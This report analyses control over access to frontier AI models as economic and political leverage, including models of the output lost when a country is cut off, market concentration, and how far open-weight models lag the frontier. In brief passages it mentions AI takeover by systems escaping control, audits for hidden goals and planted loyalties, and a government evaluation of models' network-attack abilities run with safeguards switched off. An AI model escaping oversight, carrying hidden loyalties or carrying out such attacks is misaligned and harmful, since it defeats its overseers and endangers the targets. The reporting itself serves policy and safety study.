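# Control of frontier AI models as a source of economic and political power: restricting access and excluding countries

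## The argument and the terms it needs

Control of a frontier AI model is the power to decide who may use it, for what purposes and how much. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, analyse documents, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies in the United States and China make them, and everyone else must depend on those companies for access or make do with a published model. If AI becomes a main input to the economy, as oil and electricity are, the companies that make the best models, and the governments that have authority over those companies, could gain power by threatening to withhold access.

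Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, trace this idea to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how states at the hubs of financial messaging and internet traffic can cut off their adversaries. Such a hub is a chokepoint, a place in a supply chain or network where one actor can cut others off. In AI, the hubs are a handful of products and the cloud computers that run them.

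Stated in full, the argument has six premises:

1. AI becomes central to economic output.
2. A few actors control the strongest models, and the alternatives are markedly worse.
3. Those actors can refuse access selectively, shutting out one country, company or group while they go on serving others.
4. Refusal costs the refused more than it costs the refuser, so the threat of it buys concessions.
5. The actors who hold this advantage can turn it into political power.
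6. Existing democratic checks do not reliably contain that power.

Together, the first four premises describe a bargaining position in which the controller has leverage, the ability to obtain concessions because refusal would hurt the other side more than the controller. The premises also depend on one another. For example, if a free model does the job nearly as well, losing access to the best one does little harm, and threatening to withhold it achieves little. Much therefore depends on the frontier premium, the gap in capability between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

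Someone could accept all four and conclude only that AI suppliers will drive hard bargains, as oil exporters have done. The last two premises lead to the political claim that such control threatens liberal democracy, meaning government by fair elections, with individual rights, the rule of law and limits on those in power. That step needs its own support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about catastrophe. Concentrated power alone does not establish that catastrophe will follow, so one must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

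A more dramatic version of the worry concerns power concentration in general, a shift of economic or political control to fewer people with fewer checks on them. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which AI systems displace human workers and a handful of people make all the important decisions. The routes it describes include coups with military AI, private wealth large enough to bypass governments, and interference with the public's ability to see what is going on. Refusing access is a narrower mechanism, which *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists as "asymmetric software access", where only one or a few actors can use the most advanced capabilities. It can give someone power whenever many people depend on a model that someone else can take away, even without a coup or an AI that surpasses humans at everything.

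### How a provider can switch a user off

A model begins as a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training refines the model with selected examples and feedback on its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

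The developer ends up with a file of numbers, called weights, which are the strengths of all those connections. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centers) can run the model. The file is small compared with the effort that went into making it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk and takes an afternoon to copy.

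A developer that wants to keep control of a model keeps the weights file and sells use of the model. Customers reach it through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. For example, an insurance company's software might send a claim form and a question, along with a code that identifies the company's account. The provider's computers check the code, run the model on the request and return an answer as text. The insurer never receives the weights. Chatbots on a website or a phone work in much the same way.

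Every request therefore passes through the provider. The provider can cut the insurer off by no longer accepting its code, which leaves the insurer with nothing to run. The provider can also shut a model down for everybody, as the American developer Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 under a US government order. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an administrative order can take a frontier model away from its commercial customers at any time, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy.

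The same control over access lets a provider take milder measures, such as capping the number of requests, blocking questions about certain subjects or reserving its best model for approved customers. These are all access restrictions, meaning any limits on who may use a model, which of its capabilities they may use, or how much they may use it. Exclusion is the most extreme restriction, in which a provider refuses all access to a class of users, such as a country's citizens or a competitor.

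The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks the ways of sharing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The developer loses the power to revoke access at the point on that scale where users can download the weights.

| Level of access | What users can do | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model for its own use | Outsiders have no access to lose |
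| Hosted | Use the model inside a particular app or website | Yes |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model by further training on the provider's servers | Yes, including the adapted version |
| Open-weight | Download, run, modify and share the model | No, once copies are in circulation |

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so that others can run it without the developer's consent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot undo publication. A developer that publishes weights gives up the ability to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. Download sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file still has a working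 model.

Some users still depend on others even when a model's weights are open. The largest models need so much compute and expertise that many organisations will rent them from a hosting company, which can refuse service. But another host can load the same weights and take the customer on. A developer can also keep its next model closed. The people it shuts out can keep using the open model they have, but that model will fall behind the frontier.

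Even when a provider offers a model only through an API, customers can collect its answers and use them to train their own models. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Some researchers have used it to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation spreads existing capabilities but cannot directly surpass the best model, because it relies on that model's outputs.

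A firm that is able to cut off users is not necessarily free to do so. The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* distinguishes between who develops AI models, who hosts them, and who directs what they do, which people tend to conflate. A few firms could dominate development and hosting while millions of customers set the models their tasks, much as Amazon's cloud customers decide what their rented servers do. One reader objected that these customers still depend on the dominant developers and hosts, who can cut them off. The reply was that a host depends on its customers for revenue and may owe them service by contract. Both points hold, but they bear on different premises. The objection supports the premise that selective refusal is possible, while the reply concerns the harm a firm would suffer by refusing, including lost revenue and broken contracts.

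### Companies, governments and small groups

The company is the most visible controller. It holds the weights, writes the terms of service and decides which countries to sell in. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Fried argues that once a state depends on AI as it does on other vital systems, a company gains leverage just by being able to cut off the service. Fried's example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use of its models. A military that relies on a supplier with such limits gives private executives something close to a veto over its operations.

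A government can control access without owning any servers, by forbidding companies on its territory to make sales, requiring them to obtain licences or ordering a shutdown. This control is harder for people abroad to contest than a company's. A court or legislature in a company's home country can overrule the company, but laws and norms between states are voluntary and no higher authority enforces them, as a commentary from the Australian Lowy Institute observes. Governments and companies need each other and may also come into conflict. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal describes the leading AI laboratories as indispensable partners for states and as increasingly rivalling states in power and reach.

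*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a reason to distinguish corporate power from state power even where they do similar harm to ordinary people. It argues that corporate power grows from a self-reinforcing lead in data and compute, while state power advances through surveillance and automated administration.

Power over access can also lie with a few people inside a company or a government, such as a chief executive and a handful of senior engineers, or a head of government and some loyal officials. The organisation still formally decides, but its other members may not know what is happening or may have no way to stop it. Closing a customer's account already takes very few people. Big projects used to need many willing workers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak. 80,000 Hours argues that leaders had to persuade such workforces that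 the work was good or at least acceptable, and that AI labour would remove that need.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government, while scenarios led only by company leaders account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. These figures deserve little weight, because they are one person's guesses about an outcome far more extreme than a coerced concession. But the reasoning behind the split also applies to control over access. A company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

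It matters which controller is meant, because a rule that restricts one can strengthen another. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

### Monopoly pricing, AI takeover and misuse

Economists have long objected to concentrated markets because a seller without rivals charges too much. A monopolist raises its price as long as the extra money from customers who stay exceeds what it loses from those who leave, but it still sells to anyone who pays that price. Competition specialists also worry about foreclosure. The Institute for New Economic Thinking describes how technology giants could limit rival AI developers' access to cloud computing or data, leaving fewer independent developers and less benefit for consumers. Foreclosure is also a refusal of access, so this concern overlaps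 with the argument in this report when the target is a competitor.

Foreclosure and the access argument differ in the purpose of the refusal. Foreclosure protects sales. In the access argument, the controller refuses a customer who is willing to pay, or threatens to, in order to change what the customer does elsewhere, such as the laws it passes, the allies it keeps or the criticism it publishes. The controller can do this even if the product is cheap or free. Competition policy could still weaken the threat by creating more alternatives, which a price cap would not do. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends more competition among compute providers and open distribution channels, both of which would give a refused customer other options.

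The access argument differs from the fear of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power for themselves. It applies even if AI stays under human control, and it is strongest when the model is perfectly obedient, because an obedient model serves whoever controls access to it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, judges that a world in which every country relies on AI to protect it from other people's AI would be extremely precarious, even if the systems' own goals posed no problem. Some precautions help with both dangers. For example, audits for hidden goals in a model can catch goals that arose by accident as well as loyalties that an insider planted. But technical work that only makes AI do what its operators want does not determine who those operators are.

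Misuse by outsiders, such as criminals who write malware with a model or terrorists who seek help with a biological weapon, is a reason to restrict access rather than widen it. Developers can verify who their customers are, block dangerous requests and keep the weights secret, but each of these measures also helps them refuse access selectively. Tse and colleagues describe the same conflict over open weights, whose publication spreads power beyond a small set of countries and companies but also lets malicious users remove safeguards. Neither more access nor less therefore addresses both dangers.

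An invented case separates the access argument from others. A company sells the world's best model at the same modest price to every customer. The banks, hospitals and tax office of a small foreign country run on it, and the next best model makes several times as many mistakes. When the country's parliament considers a bill to tax foreign technology companies, a director of the company tells the finance minister that if the bill passes, the company will close every account in the country at the end of the month, while neighbouring countries keep theirs. The government drops the bill. By threatening to withdraw access, a foreign company has settled a question that belonged to an elected parliament. Nobody paid an inflated price, the model did what its operators told it to do, and no criminal used it.

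## How much AI must matter to an economy before refusal hurts

The government in the invented case gave way because its banks, hospitals and tax office all ran on one company's model. If officials had used the model mainly to edit emails, parliament could have passed the tax and let the company close the accounts. The argument's first premise, that AI becomes central to economic output, therefore needs a figure for how much of an economy's output must come from AI before losing the best model does serious damage.

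### What a weaker model costs

Economists describe how an economy turns inputs into output with a formula called a production function. The best-known form is the Cobb-Douglas function. With AI as a separate input it reads:

Y = Z × A^s × X^(1−s)

Y is the country's annual output. A is the amount of useful work that AI services do, X is all other inputs, such as labour, machines and buildings, and Z is how efficiently the country combines its inputs. The exponent s, between 0 and 1, is AI's share of output. It equals the fraction of national income spent on AI services if buyers pay what the last bit of AI work is worth to them. If the amount of AI work falls by 1 per cent, output falls by about s per cent.

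Suppose a provider shuts the country out, and everyone switches to an open-weight model that gets 30 per cent less useful work done. A drops to 0.7 of its old level while Z and X stay the same, so output falls to 0.7^s of what it was. The loss is about 0.7 per cent if AI's share, s, is 2 per cent, and about 13 per cent if the share is 40 per cent. For comparison, US output fell by about 4 per cent in the recession of 2008–09.

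| AI share of output | Loss if the fallback is 10% less productive | 30% less productive | 60% less productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 4.1% | 13.3% | 30.7% |

A country refused access to a frontier model loses roughly AI's share of its economy multiplied by the gap between that model and the fallback, so the loss is small if either is close to zero. At a share of 2 per cent, the country loses about one year's ordinary growth even if the fallback does less than half the work.

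### When other inputs cannot replace AI

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that firms can replace lost AI work fairly easily with other inputs. For example, a law firm that loses its document-review model can hire more paralegals. But a hospital that loses electricity can't run its scanners by hiring more nurses, even though electricity is a small part of its budget.

A more general formula allows for such cases:

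Y = Z × [s × A^r + (1−s) × X^r]^(1/r)

Here A and X both equal 1 before the refusal, and r = 1 − 1/e, where e is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another. A lower e means poorer substitutes, and as e approaches 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. With e at 0.2, the same 30 per cent fall in A cuts output by 1.5 per cent at an AI share of 2 per cent, twice the earlier figure, and by 18.5 per cent at a share of 40 per cent. If nothing can replace AI, output falls by the full 30 per cent whatever the share, so a country could spend very little on AI and still depend on it completely.

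Replacing AI is also harder in the first weeks than after a few years, because firms need time to hire people and rewrite software. *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, gives a mild example in which developers still had a supplier. When OpenAI changed how software connects to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications that relied on it faced costly migrations.

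Poor substitution also makes the gains from better AI much smaller than the losses from worse AI, which matters for the dispute about how fast AI will change the economy. With e at 0.2 and a share of 2 per cent, a model that is 30 per cent better adds only 0.3 per cent to output, because the other inputs hold production back, while a model that is 30 per cent worse cuts output by 1.5 per cent. Modest gains from each new model therefore do not prove that a country could do without the model it has.

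### Differences in growth

Losing the best model might also slow an economy's growth, and differences in growth compound. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year with frontier AI while the other grows by 3 per cent without it, the first will be about 1.9 times as large after ten years. After only two years, the second will be 12 per cent smaller than the first, which is close to the one-off loss at an AI share of 40 per cent.

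Growth of 10 per cent a year would be extraordinary for a rich country. China came close for three decades, but largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. The comparison also assumes that the excluded country misses out on whatever others invent with frontier AI, but it could import new medicines and machines unless the exclusion covered those too.

Tom Davidson examines the extreme case of the growth argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He considers whether the leading country in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. His argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's mental work and, through robots, their physical work. At present an economy cannot quickly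 turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI it could spend the extra output on chips and robots, which would produce enough to pay for still more of them, and the growth rate would keep rising.

Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t), where Y0 is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant that sets the strength of the feedback. Under this equation, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and initially grows at 4 per cent a year, while another starts with 1 and initially grows at 2 per cent. After twenty years they produce 10 and about 1.7, so the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller. Four years later it is 26 times as large. In year 25 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, which no economy can reach. Davidson expects growth to stop at the limits of technology,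 after which other countries would catch up unless the leader had used its lead to claim the energy and materials of the solar system.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three quarters, trading among themselves, would outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The analogy is loose, because Britain must have started with less than an eighth of world output for its share to rise that much, and a country that starts with a quarter has less room to grow. A coalition with more than half is easier to imagine, because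 the United States and its allies together already produce that much.

No country is self-sufficient. Only certain firms in certain countries can perform some of the steps in making advanced chips, and Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. But a leading country whose economy doubled every year would recover quickly, and it could also withdraw from trade gradually.

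Davidson is least sure about whether the leader could keep its technology to itself. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, customers can distil the leader's models, and competing American companies would want to sell to the whole world. AI's mental work is also of limited use without workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, an American model would direct German workers in German factories, and the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban its own companies from making many profitable sales. The scenario therefore depends on large-scale exclusion, and Davidson sees two likely ways this could happen: a US-led bloc extends its chip export controls against authoritarian countries, or a small group takes power in a coup.

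A commenter in the forum discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would decline once AI systems did the research, because no human would hold the secrets. On that view, even a small country with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The reply does not address the German factories, whose owners would buy the technology rather than steal it.

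Davidson also considers a single company, which would need more physical capital than everyone else put together. It would have to increase its capital from perhaps $1 trillion to over $400 trillion before rivals caught up. If its lead lasted nine months, its stock of machines would have to double every month. Davidson first expected the stock to double about once a year soon after AGI, but later came to think a faster pace was more plausible.

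All of this is speculative, as Davidson says, and most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. The access argument holds without extreme growth, because losing 5 or 10 per cent of output would be enough to make a government reconsider a tax.

### AI's economic weight in late 2026

Only the output that depends on AI determines how much a refusal hurts an economy. Spending on AI and the revenue of AI companies are different quantities, but people often cite one of the three as evidence of another.

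Spending is the most visible measure of AI's importance to an economy, but it doesn't show how much losing access would hurt. AI-related developments could account for about a third of US economic growth, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026), a trade-press article from August. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, a third of that is about 0.7 per cent of output. Building a data center adds to output during construction, whether or not anyone later does useful work with its chips. If an insurer in Portugal lost access to a model, the harm would not depend on how much its supplier had spent on construction. Nor would it depend on the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to the stock-market filing cited in Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third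 quarter* (2026).

Revenue is a closer measure, because it reflects what users will pay for access. Nolan reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of it came from metered use, so it rises and falls with the amount of work customers give the models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on anonymous sources, that put OpenAI's revenue run rate at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, much the same as two months before. A run rate projects the revenue of a recent period over twelve months, and OpenAI would not say how it calculates its own.

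If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is annualized in the same way, the two companies' combined revenue is about $118 billion a year. World output is well over $100 trillion, so their share is about a tenth of 1 per cent. Adding Google and the other providers would raise the share, but not to near 2 per cent. Investors are betting on much more. According to *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (Jassem, 2026), AI companies will need about $6 trillion a year by 2031 to cover their costs, which is around 5 per cent of today's world output. Even at that share, a fallback that was 30 per cent less productive would reduce output by only 1.8 per cent under the Cobb-Douglas formula.

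However, revenue can seriously understate dependence. A bank might pay $1 million a year for a model that checks loans worth $500 million, and if the price halves, the bank still depends on the model just as much. Nolan notes that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Falling prices can hold down AI's share of spending even as AI does a larger share of the work.

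AI's effects on productivity indicate how much output depends on it, and these effects are still faint. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly in June 2026. They found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Its effects on total productivity growth appeared small, and the recent improvement in US productivity probably had causes older than generative AI. Effects on employment were small and mixed. The paper is preliminary, and AI changes a lot in half a year, but a sudden loss of frontier models in mid-2026 would evidently have done little damage to the US economy as a whole, though some firms would have suffered badly.

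### The case for slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three of the best-known sceptics of rapid change, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than the abilities of models, will set the pace of its effects on the economy. AI may well find promising drugs faster, for example, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to reform such processes, for instance by testing more drugs in simulation, so they do not treat the delays as permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the general view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect adoption in safety-critical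 fields to trail invention by decades.

Scientists are a good test because they use AI more than people in most occupations do. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in September. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a forty-hour week. Yet about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but biologists have to make a protein and test it in living cells. Hall notes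 that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have drawn in frequent AI users, so the average may overstate the time saved by scientists in general.

These answers suggest that losing the best model would harm science less than one might expect from the figure of seven hours a week. A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test loses little if it produces fewer of them. Much of the current use is also undemanding. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages, and a second-best model can probably summarise a paper well enough. Mathematics is different, because a stronger model can produce results that a weaker one cannot, and those results don't need to be tested in a laboratory.

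MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the fast view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total mental work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the AI total rivals the human one, research as a whole should speed up enormously, and they think a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years is likely. They accept that progress would be slower where research needs expensive or lengthy experiments, as in drug development. Both camps therefore agree that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about how much of the economy these hold back and how quickly very capable AI could remove them.

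### When refusal would start to hurt

If AI's revenue share is about 0.1 per cent at the end of 2026 and doubles every year, it would pass 2 per cent in 2031 and 10 per cent in 2033. If it doubles only every three years, it would reach 2 per cent around 2040 and 10 per cent around 2046. At 10 per cent, a fallback that is 30 per cent less productive would cost about as much as the 2008–09 recession did. Recent revenue fits either path. Anthropic's grew twelvefold in a year, while OpenAI's barely changed between September and November.

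On the fast view, refusal could do serious harm to a whole economy by the early 2030s, or sooner if AI begins to speed up research and the excluded country falls behind in growth. On the slow view, governments have perhaps another decade or more to build alternatives. But slow adoption is also slow to reverse. If a tax office has spent ten years rebuilding its procedures around a model, and the clerks who knew the old ones have retired, it cannot go back to them in a month. The bottlenecks that delay dependence are also a reason to expect that AI will be hard to replace once a country depends on it, which makes the loss larger at any given share.

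National averages also hide the industries that come to depend on AI first. If AI does 40 per cent of the work in a software company, the company's loss under the Cobb-Douglas formula is 13 per cent, even when AI's share of the national economy is close to zero. A controller could therefore pressure a government by targeting such an industry, or a single hospital system, years before the country as a whole had much to lose.

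## Who controls the strongest models and how good the alternatives are

A software company or hospital system that loses access to its model suffers lasting harm only if it can't find another one nearly as good. The argument's second premise is that it can't, because a few actors control the strongest models and the alternatives are markedly worse. These two claims need separate evidence, since an industry can have only three leading firms and still offer good substitutes for all three firms' products.

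### Why so few companies build frontier models

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while answering one more request costs very little. If training costs $1 billion, a company with a million customers must recover $1,000 from each, but one with 100 million needs only $10 from each. This economy of scale lets the larger company charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on its next model. AI developers also benefit from economies of scope, because one model can edit text, write software and help diagnose patients, which spreads the training cost over many industries.

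*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that economies of scale and scope could leave the market with one or a few dominant firms, although it found fierce competition at the time. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI's newest model had only about a 58 per cent chance of beating the fourth-ranked one when users compared their answers. Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market.

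Prices at the time barely covered the cost of running the models. Low prices benefit customers but leave developers little money for training, so they depend on investors who expect large profits later. If those investors lose patience, the number of competing developers could fall quickly.

The price of entry also keeps rising. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, developers who want to stay at the front must spend 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as the year before. If a leading model costs $500 million to train today, its successor in three years would cost $4 billion to $21 billion at those rates. Newcomers also need data and experienced researchers, both of which are scarce. In *Neural Network Effects*, his summary of the paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek adds that developers can improve popular models with data gathered from users, and that people who have learned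 one system are slow to switch.

The need for compute ties developers to cloud companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reports that OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google supplies Anthropic even though their models compete. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that large technology companies can in effect decide who succeeds in AI, because they control computing infrastructure, data, models and the products through which people use those models.

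### The leading companies and countries in 2026

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmark tests into one score. At the end of May 2026, OpenAI's best public model scored about 159 points, Google's and Anthropic's between 156 and 157, and Meta's 155. The margins of error are several points wide, so the scores don't reliably rank these four. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, owns the world's largest AI data center and could join them. A reasonable count is therefore three to five companies, all of them American. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored just under 152.

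A customer that Anthropic refuses can get a model about as good from OpenAI or Google. If the US government forbids all American companies from selling to that customer, the best model it can still get scores about eight points lower. Control of the strongest models is therefore much more concentrated in one country than in any one company.

Compute shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite about 90 per cent for the two countries together. By Epoch AI's count of leading chips, Chinese companies owned only a little over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. US export controls help to keep China's share down, and smuggled chips may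 supply about a third of its compute.

Within the United States, ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most AI compute probably still goes to users other than the frontier developers, so a rich newcomer could in principle rent enough to compete. But Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. The American position is also vulnerable because it depends on a foreign company. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026).

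### The frontier premium

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) introduces the term "frontier premium" and describes four possible futures, which depend on the size of the premium and the speed of AI progress. If progress is fast and the premium is large, the result is a "Chokepoint World", in which one company or a small group has AI that others cannot easily copy, and the United States has the means and the incentive to restrict access to it.

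Researchers usually measure the premium as a lag in months, counting back from the best open-weight model on a given day to when the best closed model was at the same level. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of a model OpenAI had released in December. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only skill at attacking computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds two results from the autumn.

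| Published | Evaluator | What the tests covered | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Many abilities combined | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
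| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Four months is a low estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI resampled its test results many times to allow for chance, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It averaged eight points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

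The lag may be longer than even six or seven months. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The leading companies also hold back some of their best models from release, so outside comparisons don't include them.

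The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, and the lag was slightly longer in early 2026. On cyber skills, however, UK AISI found that the lag narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months.

### The evaluation of Kimi K3

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that UK AISI had ever measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was an early test of whether open-weight developers could follow. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July, a week after its launch and shortly before the planned release of its weights.

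The two institutes used two main tests. One, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's software into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never took control of the target, the most severe outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

The other test was a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models had done so six and seven times in ten.

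UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than other models'. The simulated network had no defenders and included a deliberate way in, and the test did not penalise models for setting off alarms. Success there shows that a model can attack a small, poorly protected network, but does not show whether it could attack a well-defended one.

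To measure the most each model could do, the institutes also switched off the closed models' safeguards, which block many requests of this kind. Ordinary customers get the closed models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The open model might therefore be more useful to a security team without special approval, even though it is weaker.

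The size of the premium also depends on how hard the work is. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed 40 per cent fewer steps and about 85 per cent fewer full attacks than the best closed models. On easier tasks the gap disappears. UK AISI looked at cyber tasks that the open model GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 both solved every time. At list prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A business that needs AI only for tasks like these would save money by switching to the open model. Losing frontier access would affect a country mainly where its people use AI for the hardest problems.

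### How followers catch up

Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier with far less compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese developers keep up partly because companies routinely copy each other's advances. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, several competitors had their own within months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out how it was done and catch up.

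Distillation helps developers catch up faster, because training on a stronger model's answers lets them skip some of the trial and error that produced its abilities. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

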